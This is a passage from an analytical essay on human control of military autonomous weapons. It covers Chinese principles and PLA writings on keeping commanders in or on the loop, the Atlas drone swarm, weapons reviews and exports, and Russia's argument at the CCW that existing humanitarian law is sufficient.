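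If "major" refers to size, the understanding also leaves out some of the most dangerous cases. During a crisis over Taiwan, for example, an automated air defence battery might mistake an American patrol aircraft for an incoming missile and shoot it down. Firing one missile at one aircraft is a small military action, but it could start a war. If "major" refers to possible consequences, the understanding covers this case, but it also covers almost any shot between American and Chinese forces. Both navies would then have to reconsider the guns that automatically defend their ships.

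Some qualifier is reasonable because a promise to involve a human in every military decision would be impossible to keep when a missile is seconds away, and neither government would take it seriously for long. The two governments could much more easily keep a promise that software will not start a war, and that promise addresses the danger that probably worries both presidents most. They also give up little by making it, because no leader wants to hand that decision to a machine.

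China's own principles have no such threshold. In 2021 it wanted "relevant weapon systems" to be under human control, regardless of the scale of the action. If Xi accepted the wording about major actions, he agreed to something narrower than China had been asking of everyone for five years. However, Bessent was speaking off the cuff, so his adjectives can't be read as precise legal terms.

### Are the principles any weaker than other countries'?

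Critics object that nobody can enforce China's principles. The documents do not provide for inspections or penalties and do not define "relevant" weapons. The Next Web dismissed the 2021 paper as "gibberish", and Hiebert thinks China's hedging on autonomous weapons can mean whatever a reader wants.

China's defenders can reply that other powers' principles are self-imposed too. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that calls for systems to be "robust, steerable, controllable", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). No foreign inspector will check whether they are, and a president can replace the memorandum. The REAIM declarations are not binding either. Hiebert also cites a January 2026 memo in which the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to eliminate "bureaucratic barriers" to military AI and planned to use AI agents even for "kill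 chain execution".

This reply answers the complaint about enforcement. But the two documents differ in one respect: the American memorandum directs the government's own agencies, while China's principles are advice to countries in general. An official who ignores the memorandum disobeys an order, and legislators or journalists can ask why. The PLA may have strict internal rules about autonomous weapons, but outsiders have never seen them and so cannot hold the PLA to them.

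Most of China's wording is too vague for anyone to tell whether China is following it. The exception is the 2021 clause on suspension, because a foreign buyer of a Chinese drone could test whether a stop command works and what the drone does when it loses contact. In 2025 and 2026 China left suspension out but kept the phrase "under human control", which nobody can test in the same way.

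## How Chinese military writers divide roles between humans and machines

The PLA has published no rules on autonomous weapons, but its officers and researchers write extensively about future war, mostly for one another. Most want a human commander in charge, but they disagree about how much the commander should decide personally, especially once fighting becomes too fast for a person to follow.

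### Intelligentized warfare

The PLA describes its modernization as three overlapping processes. Mechanization gives an army tanks, ships and aircraft, and informatization connects them through networks. Intelligentization adds AI that interprets data, proposes plans and guides weapons. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop et al., 2026) identifies integration as the key to the PLA's goals for intelligentization.

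Kania reports that Xi Jinping told the 2017 Party congress to speed up "military intelligentization". *国防支出首提“智能化”,专家解读* (Guo, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a military spokesman listed intelligentization among the priorities for defence spending for the first time. A military expert told Guo that China had basically completed mechanization but had only just begun intelligentization. Much of the writing is therefore about a future army.

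Chinese military writers expect unmanned systems to take the central role on the battlefield while humans withdraw to the rear to set strategy and command campaigns, according to NIDS (2022), the Japanese defence ministry's research institute. Even in the rear, officers would share decisions with AI. Chinese theorists see the most potential for autonomy in the air, according to *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSBA.

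Kania points out that Chinese strategists write about "AI weapons" or "intelligentized weapons" more often than "autonomous weapons". These terms emphasize a weapon's intelligence, whereas the Geneva talks focus on how independently it acts.

### How much weight each text carries

| Text | Who issues it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Xi's speeches and defence white papers | The Party leadership and the government | The official line, with little operational detail |
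| *Science of Military Strategy* (2020 edition) | The PLA's National Defence University | What senior officers study |
| PLA Daily | The Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces | What the leadership allows in print |
| Articles by military researchers | Individual authors, for example at the Academy of Military Sciences | Expert opinion, including disagreement |
| Television footage and advertising | State media and manufacturers | What the makers want people to believe about a weapon |

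The PLA's combat regulations would outrank most of these, but it keeps them secret.

The *Science of Military Strategy* is a core textbook on how to plan and conduct wars. Its 2020 edition has new material on intelligentization, according to China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*, so the subject has at least gained a larger place in the education of senior officers. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, which belongs to the US Air Force, calls the book a "capstone document" on current strategy in the introduction to its English translation, *2020 Science of Military Strategy*. The safer description is in the institute's *Unmasking the Devil in the Details*, which calls the book a textbook and "not a bible", with an influence on PLA leaders that is "almost impossible to gauge". The institute translated the book by machine and expects errors, which can make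 it hard to tell whether a sentence puts the human in the loop or on the loop.

Everything in PLA Daily is authorised, but many of its articles on AI come from its "Military Forum" page, where officers argue for different views. A single article therefore shows that an opinion is permitted. A claim that the newspaper repeats for years is better evidence of the PLA's position.

The Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's leading research institute, also helps develop the technology. Kania reports that the academy and its partners set up a centre in Tianjin to work on autonomy and the coordination of unmanned systems, such as undersea drones.

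### Commanders decide, machines execute

The most common view is that AI assists a human commander, who makes the decisions. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (October 2021), by the American defence research organisation CNA, analysed 52 Chinese articles and found that most of the writers expected humans to stay in command. Xi, echoing Mao, has determined that humans, not machines, are the decisive factor in war, according to an article described in the June 2022 issue of CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report*.

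On 31 December 2024, PLA Daily explained why humans should keep making battlefield decisions, in an article covered by The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). According to the article, AI works within limits its programmers set, and its responses often lack originality. It cannot reflect on its actions or take responsibility for them, and nobody can fully see how it reaches its conclusions. The article recommends that "humans plan and AI executes" and that "final decisions rest with human commanders".

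These two formulas are not equivalent. Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a road for tanks, and the drone finds one and destroys it. The human planned and the AI executed, so the first formula is satisfied. The second is satisfied only if the final decision was to launch the drone, rather than to strike the tank. The article gives autonomous missile defence as a case where human operators typically make the final decision, which suggests that the term refers to the strike. But some missile defences, such as the automatic guns on warships, can fire without human approval.

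A researcher at the PLA's Naval Research Academy divided the roles in more detail in March 2022, as CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2022) relates in its April issue:

- **Before the mission**, people write algorithms that keep the machines within the laws of war, plan the operation, and decide when and how to use unmanned systems.
- **During the mission**, they monitor the machines, redirect them when the situation changes, and can intervene.
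- **Afterwards**, they evaluate the results and adjust the next operation.

He says humans are needed during the mission because autonomous systems cannot yet cope with a rapidly changing battlefield and because people must be able to make them obey the law. The first reason will weaken as the technology improves, but the second will not necessarily, although engineers might one day argue that software applies the law better than tired soldiers do.

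Some writers put more emphasis on the technology. Chinascope's *Theoretical, Strategic, and Operational Foundations of Intelligentized Warfare* summarises a PLA Daily article, republished in January 2026, that treats data and algorithms as decisive and calls for faster command processes. One can reconcile this with Xi's view because humans collect the data and write the algorithms, but the decisive humans may then be programmers rather than commanders.

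### From in the loop to on the loop

Also in March 2022, PLA Daily published an article whose title calls "human-on-the-loop" the development trend in command systems. According to CNA, the article argues that having a human in the loop is an intermediate stage, in which computers already take over some of the commander's work, and that people will trust AI more as it becomes more reliable. They will then stop controlling machines directly, according to the article, but a commander will still be able to change the machines' direction, speed or targets.

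The authors present growing trust as progress, but it also invites automation bias, which weakens the supervision they want to keep.

Speed is the main reason for wanting the change. An article in PLA Daily (2021) lists how long armies took to observe, decide and strike in recent wars:

| War | Time for one cycle |
|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | About 3 days |
| Kosovo, 1999 | About 3 hours |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | 19 minutes |
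| Iraq, 2003 | 10 minutes |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | Almost real time |

The article concludes that decisions based only on a commander's experience have become too slow, but the figures don't quite support this. In Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan's best-known armed drones each carried both a camera and missiles, and a crew on the ground flew them remotely. The cycle became shorter because nobody had to pass the target to another unit, and there was still a human in the loop. Speed becomes a reason to remove people only when a few seconds' thought is too long, as in missile defence, or when the enemy cuts the link to the crew.

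### Out of the loop

A minority of the writers CNA studied expected humans to leave the loop. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim 2026) reports that PLA Daily also discusses this possibility, but usually as autonomy within set bounds, with a commander who keeps the authority to intervene. Humans are then absent from particular tasks but not from the whole operation.

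Other officers see the possibility as a danger. An article in PLA Daily (2020) warned that human supervision could weaken greatly or disappear at every level, from battlefield tactics to strategic decisions. It described a scenario in which AI systems locate missile silos and aircraft carriers as soon as war begins and design rapid strikes on them, leaving the other side so little time to respond that it would be tempted to attack first. The article explained that armies might accept this danger because no great power dares to fall behind its rivals, which leaves them in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does what is safest for itself and all end up less safe.

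*China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study of 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 by Georgetown University's CSET, found that many experts worried about using AI that is not trustworthy enough. In 2020, Kania found no clear evidence that the PLA was keener than other militaries to remove humans from decisions. She expected the PLA to keep humans in or on the loop in the near term, mainly for technical reasons, but thought this could change if a human in the loop became a liability.

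### A study of 145,000 PLA Daily articles

Jaehwan Lim, a political scientist at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, tested how consistently PLA Daily insists on human command. He collected more than 145,000 articles from January 2018 to June 2026, used keywords to select about 57,000 on AI, command or Party control, and searched their full text for combinations of words and phrases that appeared near each other. He counted an article as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave a human the final decision or the responsibility for it, in words such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop".

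| | 2018 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles that mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6-fold |
| Articles that affirm the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4-fold |

Lim concludes that the newspaper has kept insisting on human command as its enthusiasm for AI has grown. The figures support this, but the share of AI articles that affirm human command rose only slightly, from 4.7 per cent in 2018 to 6.1 per cent in 2025. Articles connecting AI with command roughly tripled over the same period, so the affirmations grew only a little faster than that discussion.

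Lim acknowledges most of the method's limits. The method counts phrases without interpreting each article, so "human-in-the-loop" might come from an author who considers it a temporary stage, like those who wrote about the development trend in 2022. An official newspaper also cannot show what officers privately believe, so Lim treats the results as evidence of "institutional commitment" and not of sincerity. Even that may be slightly too strong, since the leadership can tolerate a slogan for years without giving orders based on it.

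### The Party's distrust of machines and commanders

The PLA serves the Communist Party rather than the state, and Mao's principle that the Party commands the gun still holds. Political commissars share authority with commanders, and Party committees make major decisions. Kania infers that leaders who fear losing the Party's "absolute command" will be reluctant to hand control to individual officers, "let alone machines". Commissars cannot discipline an autonomous weapon, which may misinterpret its orders, and an enemy may deceive it or take it over.

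But the Party has its own reasons to prefer machines to officers. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters. A machine would not refuse orders on grounds of conscience, take bribes or plot against the leadership. Machines might also make up for poor officers. The PLA criticises some of its commanders for "five incapables": they cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. In 2022, researchers from a PLA unit predicted that algorithms would give commanders of average intelligence the genius of history's greatest generals, according to CNA.

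The Party's distrust of machines and its distrust of its own officers favour different weapons. If leaders mainly fear that machines will act against orders, they will want dependable communications and a stop command. Leaders more worried about disobedient officers will want machines that carry out orders from the top with as few people in between as possible. AI that helps headquarters see and direct everything addresses both fears, but only while the links to headquarters survive. CSBA found that Chinese theorists expect AI to improve centralised decision-making.

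The purges of 2026 have made the question more urgent. In January China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. Lim says they were the last two top military leaders with substantial operational experience, and that only Xi and one other member remain on the seven-member commission. He suggests that Xi may be counting on AI to replace the competence he has removed. Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, whose study of PLA procurement requests Lim discusses, also think China's leaders may use AI to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps.

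PLA Daily gives almost no support to replacing human commanders with machines. It defends human command mostly on professional grounds, arguing that someone has to bear the responsibility for war and a machine cannot. Operational arguments outnumber arguments from Party control by well over twenty to one, though Lim cautions that officers can also use professional language to defend their own standing. It is plausible that Xi is turning to AI because he distrusts his generals, but this remains an inference. China would have reason to buy military AI even if he trusted every general, because the United States is buying it too.

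Lim's more important point is that officers who have seen their superiors disappear may exaggerate their units' readiness. If planning software uses their reports, a commander who makes the final decision may still be choosing among plans based on false figures. The problem is much smaller for software that recognises ships in radar images, because it does not learn from readiness reports. Lim found well over a hundred articles that discuss AI together with data quality, but none that connects the purges with false reporting and its effects on military AI. He acknowledges that censors would be unlikely to allow one.

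### The Atlas swarm and the GJ-11

In March 2026, Chinese state television showed the Atlas, a drone swarm made by the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC). According to CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), one launch vehicle carries 48 fixed-wing drones and releases one every three seconds, and a single operator can control up to 96. The drones can carry cameras, jammers or explosives. In the demonstration, the system picked out a command vehicle from three similar-looking targets, and a drone struck it. An engineer said that the swarm had "autonomously identified" the vehicle and would now carry out "an autonomous strike".

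The footage doesn't make clear whether the operator approved the target between the identification and the strike or only watched. *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026) quotes a stronger claim that CETC's engineers made on Chinese state television. They said that even with "zero signal", the drones can finish the mission together "without human controls". Hosford finds this more credible because Chinese civilian companies report similar advances. But those reports are also manufacturers' claims, and hitting one of three vehicles on a test range is much easier than finding the right one in a town.

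Under China's 2022 working paper, people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. If the engineers are right, the Atlas would fail this condition, at least when it flies on without a signal. It would still fit the slogan about humans planning and AI executing.

The GJ-11 "Sharp Sword" is a stealthy combat drone meant to fly as a "loyal wingman" alongside crewed aircraft. It has reached operational testing and is supposed to have a high degree of autonomy in navigation, electronic warfare and strikes, according to Gerald Mako's *Compliance by Design III* (Lieber Institute, 2026). A crew overseeing two or three such aircraft can give each one far more attention than an Atlas operator can give each drone. But radio signals can reveal a stealthy aircraft's position, which is a reason to transmit as little as possible.

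### One operator and 96 drones

Suppose two Atlas vehicles launch 48 drones each, side by side, and the drones arrive over the enemy in the same order and at the same intervals as they were launched. The last pair would arrive 2 minutes and 21 seconds after the first. Suppose also that the operator supervising them needs 15 seconds to look at a picture, compare it with the map and decide.

| What the operator does | Decisions | Time needed |
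|---|---|---|
| Approves a separate target for each of the 96 drones | 96 | 24 minutes |
| Approves 12 targets, with four armed drones for each and 48 drones for scouting and jamming | 12 | 3 minutes |
| Checks only 10 targets that the software marks as doubtful | 10 | 2 minutes 30 seconds |
| Approves the attack as a whole | 1 | 15 seconds |

Approving every drone's target would take about ten times as long as the attack itself, so the operator can check at most nine of the 96 targets. If the software has chosen five wrong targets and he picks his nine at random, he has about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

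Checking only the doubtful targets is almost feasible, but the operator then depends on the software to flag them. If it classifies a school bus as a troop carrier with high confidence, it will not flag the bus for him to check.

He also has to act once he notices a mistake. He can stop the whole swarm in a moment, but that ends the attack. To stop only the drone diving at the bus, he must find out which of the 96 it is, and by then it may have hit.

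A commander can make the operator's task much easier by launching the scout drones first, which CCTV reports the Atlas can do. If the scouts find 12 targets ten minutes before the armed drones arrive, the operator has 50 seconds to review each one, which is enough to notice a school bus. The targets may move in the meantime, so the armed drones would have to get the operator's approval for any new target or leave it alone. One person can exercise real control over 96 drones, but only by approving a few targets in advance and forbidding the swarm to add others on its own. CETC has not shown whether the Atlas works this way.

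### Weapons reviews and exports

China must review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, but Mako finds that China does not publish detailed procedures as many Western states do. Article 70 of its National Defense Law affirms the duty to observe treaties, which makes a review obligatory in principle. The article does not establish who carries out the review, when it happens or whether a lawyer can stop a project.

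In 2020 Kania found no public PLA policy on testing and no known Chinese counterpart to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in American weapons. The PLA also had no legal career path directly comparable to that of American military lawyers, though some officers wanted legal experts in the chain of command. The Academy of Military Sciences held a conference on the legal issues of military AI in 2019. The experts in the CSET study thought the PLA's standards, testing and evaluation were not rigorous enough.

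Mako concludes that China often subordinates the laws of war to military priorities when it develops weapons, but his evidence doesn't fully support this. He shows that outsiders can find little proof of early legal vetting, which would also be true if China vetted its weapons carefully in secret. The lack of proof is still serious, because neither foreign governments nor buyers can check whether the weapons were vetted.

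Mako reports that Chinese armed drones such as the Wing Loong II and the CH-4 have gone to dozens of states and reached more than a dozen conflict zones. He describes them as essentially remote-controlled aircraft, with autonomy limited to navigation and basic targeting. Exporters need approval from the State Council and the Central Military Commission, as well as certificates naming the user and the purpose. These controls do not establish how well a weapon's software distinguishes soldiers from civilians. China probably has even less control over later changes to the drones where production has moved abroad, as with the CH-4 factories that Kania lists in Pakistan, Myanmar and Saudi Arabia.

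A buyer that is party to Additional Protocol I must carry out its own review, which requires test results or access to the software. Small components make this review harder. Hosford describes a Chinese company, Xuzhou Shuotai Technology, that advertises a vision module with "autonomous target recognition" for a ten-inch quadcopter. If a soldier fits one to a drone that the army has already reviewed as a remote-controlled weapon, the drone may start choosing targets by itself, and the old review no longer describes it.

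## Russia's argument that existing law is enough

Russia opposes a treaty on autonomous weapons, a moratorium on them and any change to humanitarian law to address them. It has argued this in Geneva and New York for years, often repeating whole sentences from earlier papers. The Russian Federation's *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) contains most of the argument. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2024) includes another paper, on Russia's "approaches", which Russia gave the group in March 2024. Gerald Mako's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, cites that paper and reduces Russia's approach to two propositions: humans must remain accountable for lethal force, and each state decides how.

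Russia never sets out its reasoning step by step, but one can reconstruct it from the papers:

1. International humanitarian law applies fully to LAWS.
2. The law binds people, not machines, so a person is always responsible for an attack.
3. Highly automated weapons already in service are not LAWS, and they show that automation can comply with the law.
4. Autonomy can make attacks more precise and so spare civilians.
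5. States already review new weapons under Article 36.
6. The principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience cannot by themselves justify a ban.

Russia concludes that states need no new instrument, no moratorium and no adaptation of the law.

### Applicable law and sufficient law

Anand and Puscas found that every proposal they compared in 2022 stated or implied that humanitarian law applies. However, the law can apply without being sufficient. Chile and Mexico argued that the fundamental rules date from a time when humans made the value judgements at the moment they used force.

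The rule of proportionality forbids excessive harm, but it sets no limit on how old the information behind an attack may be. A pilot who sees a bus pull up beside his target can weigh the new danger and turn away, while a commander who makes the judgement in the morning, for a machine that will attack in the afternoon, can weigh only what he expects to be there. The rule applies to both.

Russia replies in its papers that the law's restrictions cover all weapons "without exception". In November 2024 it again told the CCW's members that the law "does not need to be adapted" (Russian Federation, 2024). Neither statement answers Chile and Mexico, which had already accepted that the law applies. A better reply would be that general rules have worked for new weapons before. The diplomats who wrote Additional Protocol I in 1977 did not have today's armed drones in mind, but lawyers apply its rules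 to drones without a special treaty.

In a June 2026 paper on military AI, Russia described a "unified and clear understanding" of how existing law works in practice as "a necessary precondition" for states to fulfil their obligations. States have no such understanding yet, which is partly why Russia wants more talks. Russia thus came close to conceding that existing law will be enough only once states agree how to read it. If they agreed, for example, on how long a weapon may search without fresh orders, this would constrain armies much as a new rule would, though Russia could correctly say that interpreting a law is formally different from making one.

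### A law for people

In the same paper, Russia wrote that the law's requirements "apply to humans rather than to machines". This is sound, because a court cannot try a machine. Russia holds the official who assigns a weapon's mission and orders its use responsible for that use, and expects that official to know how the weapon works. According to Anand and Puscas, Russia added in its July 2022 paper that soldiers study humanitarian law and that legal advisers review combat documents and assist commanders.

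None of this determines how much control the responsible person must have. Suppose one colonel sends an armed robot vehicle to search a quarry for an hour, and another sends an identical vehicle to search a whole province for a month. Both have assigned a mission and are responsible for it, but after a week the second colonel has little idea who his vehicle is encountering. If the law required only that somebody be responsible, both orders would be acceptable. Russia recommends limits on area and duration but lets each state decide whether to set them.

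Acheson reports that in July 2022 Cuba found it confusing that Russia described an autonomous weapon as operating without any human involvement, yet held a human accountable for what it did. Russia replied that the individual who decides to use the weapon is responsible. This resolves the contradiction, because a person can order an attack and then take no part in it, but punishing that person afterwards would not help the people the weapon killed.

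The ICRC also holds that the law addresses people, but it wants human control to guide the drafting of a binding instrument, even if the text does not explicitly require that control.

### What Russia calls a lethal autonomous weapon

Russia's case depends heavily on which weapons count as LAWS. Russia's 2018 paper *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* quotes a broad definition that its Defence Ministry was using. The ministry defined an autonomous weapons system as unmanned equipment, other than a munition, that performs "military and support tasks" by remote control, autonomously or by a combination of the two.

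A year later, Russia's *Potential opportunities and limitations of military uses of lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2019) proposed a much narrower definition for the GGE. The definition covers "unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that carry out combat and support missions "without any involvement of the operator". Russia repeated it, almost unchanged, in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General.

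The table compares both definitions with the working description the GGE adopted in September 2026, which covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention.

| System | Defence Ministry, quoted in 2018 | Russia's proposal since 2019 | GGE, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed drone that can attack only when a pilot steers it | Yes | No | No |
| Loitering munition that finds its own target | No, it is a munition | No, it is a munition | Yes |
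| Robot combat vehicle that finds and attacks targets alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same vehicle, with an operator who sometimes steps in | Yes | No, on a literal reading | Yes |
| Unarmed supply truck that drives itself | Yes | Perhaps, if support missions are enough | No |

The most important difference concerns loitering munitions. The 2019 definition excludes munitions, and its Russian text uses the same word for them, *boyepripas*, that appears in the usual Russian term for a loitering munition, *barrazhiruyushchiy boyepripas*. The definition therefore leaves out a weapon that many people would name first as an example of an autonomous weapon. Russia also opposes discussing drones in this context at all, because it classes them as highly automated systems.

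In 2018, Russia objected to defining LAWS only by the functions of identifying a target and giving the command to strike, because the definition would then include automated weapons already in use. It also feared that such a definition would signal a wish to reserve these functions for humans. The fear has some basis, since many states do want to regulate whatever the definition covers. But states could also classify a ship's defence gun as autonomous and still permit it.

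The GGE's September 2026 description is close to the kind Russia had resisted. Russia could accept it without giving up much, because a working description does not restrict anything.

The narrow definition also supports Russia's claim that it is too early for rules. In 2018 Russia complained of "speculative discussions divorced from reality", partly because no LAWS were in operation. Under its definition, that could remain the case for a very long time, because an army that gives an operator a minor part in each mission can keep calling its weapons highly automated, however many decisions the software makes.

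### Evidence from weapons already in service

Russia excludes existing weapons from the discussion of LAWS but also uses them as evidence. It argues that a high degree of automation lets these weapons operate in fast-changing combat with adequate discrimination and accuracy, and therefore in compliance with the law. But they are good evidence about LAWS only if they are similar enough to predict how LAWS will behave, and in that case they belong in the discussion. Russia could reply that existing weapons are different enough to exclude but still similar enough to offer some evidence, as the safety record of cruise control has some bearing on driverless cars. Such limited evidence is still a modest basis for deciding that no new rules are needed.

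The Russian Federation gave one concrete example in 2018, the use of unguided bombs and "smart" bombs against the same target. Guided bombs are more accurate, but a person usually chooses the target and the guidance only steers the bomb to it. A bomb can land within a metre of its aim point and still destroy the wrong house. Russia's definition of LAWS also excludes munitions, so it does not cover the bombs in this example.

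Russia has become more confident about the performance of LAWS, which it said did not yet exist. In its 2019 paper, it "presumes" that "potential LAWS" can be more efficient than a human operator. In its 2024 paper, it says it is "common knowledge" that LAWS can be more effective. The 2019 paper mentions presentations states gave at an earlier session, but neither paper reports a test or an error rate.

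The claim may well be true for some tasks. The PIR Center's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament* (2024), a chapter from a Russian think tank that largely endorses the government's position, points out that machines cannot act out of vengeance, panic or fear. Russia's own list of human weaknesses includes mistakes, exhaustion and, more oddly, the operator's "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes". Such attitudes can lead a soldier to murder people of another faith, but they can also lead him to refuse an order to fire into a crowd. A machine without them would do neither on its own, so its conduct would depend more on the people giving the orders.

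Mako objects that Russia's use of drones in Ukraine has made civilians less safe. The war is weak evidence about how accurately a fully autonomous weapon would attack, because people steer most of these drones or choose their targets. It is better evidence against the assumption that precision protects civilians, because an operator can deliberately aim a precise weapon at them.

### Reviews that other states cannot see

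Russia considers weapons reviews effective at screening weapons. In its 2024 submission, it maintains that states regulate these reviews well at the national level, so a universal mandatory mechanism is unnecessary. It would accept a voluntary exchange of good practices, subject to limits for national security and trade secrets. In 2019 Russia described its own system, under which it checks prototypes at every stage of development and continues to check weapons in service. The in-service checks are valuable for software that changes with each update.

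Outsiders cannot tell how well this system works, because Article 36 lets Russia keep the findings of its weapons reviews secret. *Red Flags of Automating Violence* (Acheson, 2024) reports that Russia argued at the GGE's March 2024 session that a review does not automatically prohibit a weapon that is incompatible with humanitarian law. Acheson takes Russia's remarks to suggest that it thinks it may build any weapon it wants without explaining itself. This interpretation goes somewhat further than Russia's statement, since a weapon that nobody can use lawfully is unlawful whatever the review's own legal effect. But other governments have little reason to feel reassured by a review that they cannot see and that does not by itself stop the weapon.

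The PIR Center concedes that no international body oversees the reviews, that no established standards exist for them, and that the vast majority of states have no review procedure. This is hard to reconcile with Russia's assurance that states regulate their reviews well.

Russia proposes that more states join Additional Protocol I and that existing members withdraw their reservations. This would require more states to review weapons, but it would not enforce the requirement. Russia itself weakened the protocol's supervision in 2019 by withdrawing its acceptance of the fact-finding commission that can investigate alleged violations.

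### The Martens Clause

Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat and law professor, proposed the Martens Clause at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. It provides that in cases that treaties do not cover, civilians and combatants remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Many campaigners argue that a machine that decides whom to kill violates both the principles and the dictates.

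Since 2021 Russia has repeatedly argued, in nearly the same words, that the Martens Clause's principles of humanity and public conscience cannot be "the absolute and sole sufficient condition" for restricting a type of weapon. This is hard to deny, because people disagree about what public conscience dictates. But most supporters of a treaty also cite distinction, proportionality and accountability. And a new treaty requires only that governments agree to it, whether or not the Martens Clause already prohibits autonomous weapons.

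The PIR Center attributes to Russia the bolder reading that the clause can be used only to judge human behaviour, including decisions about programming and using a weapon, because nobody can demand humanity from a machine. This reading does not help Russia much, because letting a machine choose whom to kill is also a human decision, so the clause can apply to it.

In the International Court of Justice's case on nuclear weapons, Russia argued in 1995 that later treaties had made the Martens Clause redundant. The court disagreed a year later and called the clause an effective means of addressing rapid changes in military technology. Mako now lists the clause among the rules that Russia considers sufficient to govern autonomous weapons. Russia can hold both views if the clause guides how armies use a weapon but cannot ban one.

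The PIR Center also proposes that new bans require clear evidence that a weapon can under no circumstances comply with the core principles of humanitarian law. Like China's proposed ban, a treaty that met this requirement could only confirm existing law. The evidence would also be hard to gather before armies had used the weapon. Russia nevertheless belongs to the protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted before armies had used the lasers widely.

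### Unnecessary or merely premature

Russia's conclusion would not follow even if all six premises were true, because it also requires that existing law be clear enough to guide commanders and that states obey it. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), which explains Russia's vote against a UN resolution on LAWS, says the solution should be sought "first and foremost" in good-faith implementation of existing rules. A week later, 45 states and the European Union told the CCW's members that they remained "gravely concerned" about reports of Russian non-compliance.

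Russia could reply that the same objection applies to a new treaty, since a government that ignores existing law might ignore the treaty too. This is a serious reply, but it would also count against most of the laws of war. A treaty can also make violations easier to recognise, because investigators could more easily show that an army had used a forbidden type of weapon than that a commander had expected excessive harm.

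Someone who thinks the existing rules are adequate can still support a moratorium until tests show that machines can follow those rules. Russia objects that hasty decisions could hinder technological progress and civilian robotics, and China makes a similar argument against general prohibitions.

Russia sometimes calls new rules unnecessary and sometimes calls them premature. If existing law is sufficient, a treaty will not become necessary later. But in 2025 Russia saw no convincing reasons for new restrictions on weapons with AI "as of now", and in June 2026 it wrote that discussing restrictions would be premature until states had agreed on a "basic language", describing the world as "at the very beginning" of discussing new military technologies. The GGE had by then been meeting for nine years, and two months later the ICRC found that the group's draft reflected areas of convergence among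 the parties. Russia asks for common definitions first, but it has not promised to negotiate restrictions once states agree on them.

### "Responsible use"

Russia also rejects the non-binding norms that Western governments promote as responsible military AI. In its 2025 submission on the subject, it wrote that the concept rests on "controversial criteria unknown to international law". In June 2026 it asked who decides, and by what criteria, whether a state's use of AI is responsible. It expects the countries that write the standards to keep "complete freedom of action" while "undesirable" countries face constraints. It calls the REAIM summits destructive because a small group of states would agree on standards there and impose them on everyone else.

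The complaint about who decides what counts as "responsible" is fair, because the word has no fixed legal meaning and a powerful state could apply it selectively. But existing law has the same problem. Commanders must judge what harm is "excessive" and what precautions are "feasible", and their own governments are usually the first to review those judgments. If vague terms are acceptable in humanitarian law, vagueness alone is not a reason to reject a norm of responsible use.

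Russia applies the same objection to more technical standards. In 2025 it rejected "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability" as terms with no general relation to law. But in 2021 it wrote that limits on a weapon's tasks and area of use could increase predictability "and thereby also promote compliance" with humanitarian law. It also lists greater reliability among its own means of control. Russia evidently values some of these qualities but does not want other states to be able to demand them.

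The suspicion that these norms serve the leading powers has also become less persuasive. The United States was thought to benefit from them, yet it joined Russia in refusing to sign at the 2026 summit.

### Great-power identity or military advantage

The simplest explanation for Russia's position is that it wants autonomous weapons. Russia lags behind the United States and China in AI research, has a large territory to defend, and has a defence industry that wants to keep developing its unmanned systems. It may hope that AI will narrow the gap with Western armies. A treaty could hinder this, and a definition that excludes drones and loitering munitions protects the weapons Russia already has.

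The political scientist Anna Nadibaidze thinks this explanation is incomplete. She argues that a state that believed it was losing a race would have reason to support limits on the leaders. She analysed Russia's written and spoken statements on autonomous weapons at CCW meetings from 2014 to March 2022 and interpreted them in light of Russia's view of itself as a great power. The main ideas in her account are that the world should have several centres of power and that the other great powers must treat Russia as an equal.

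Many of Russia's statements fit this account. Russia warns against dividing weapons into "good" and "bad" according to the political preferences of a group of states, and insists that each state choose its own forms of control. Nadibaidze also notes that Russia once allowed that "meaningful human control" might be a useful concept, but by 2019 was warning that it could serve narrow national interests. She finds a similar distrust of the cluster munitions treaty, whose definition a Russian official said was tailored to the interests of individual states.

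Nadibaidze's objection to the simpler explanation is not decisive. A state that is behind may expect to catch up, or may think that cheap autonomous weapons will help it more than they help its richer rivals. It may also doubt that its rivals would obey a treaty. Nadibaidze herself describes Russia as one of the most active developers of unmanned systems, so it was not behind in everything.

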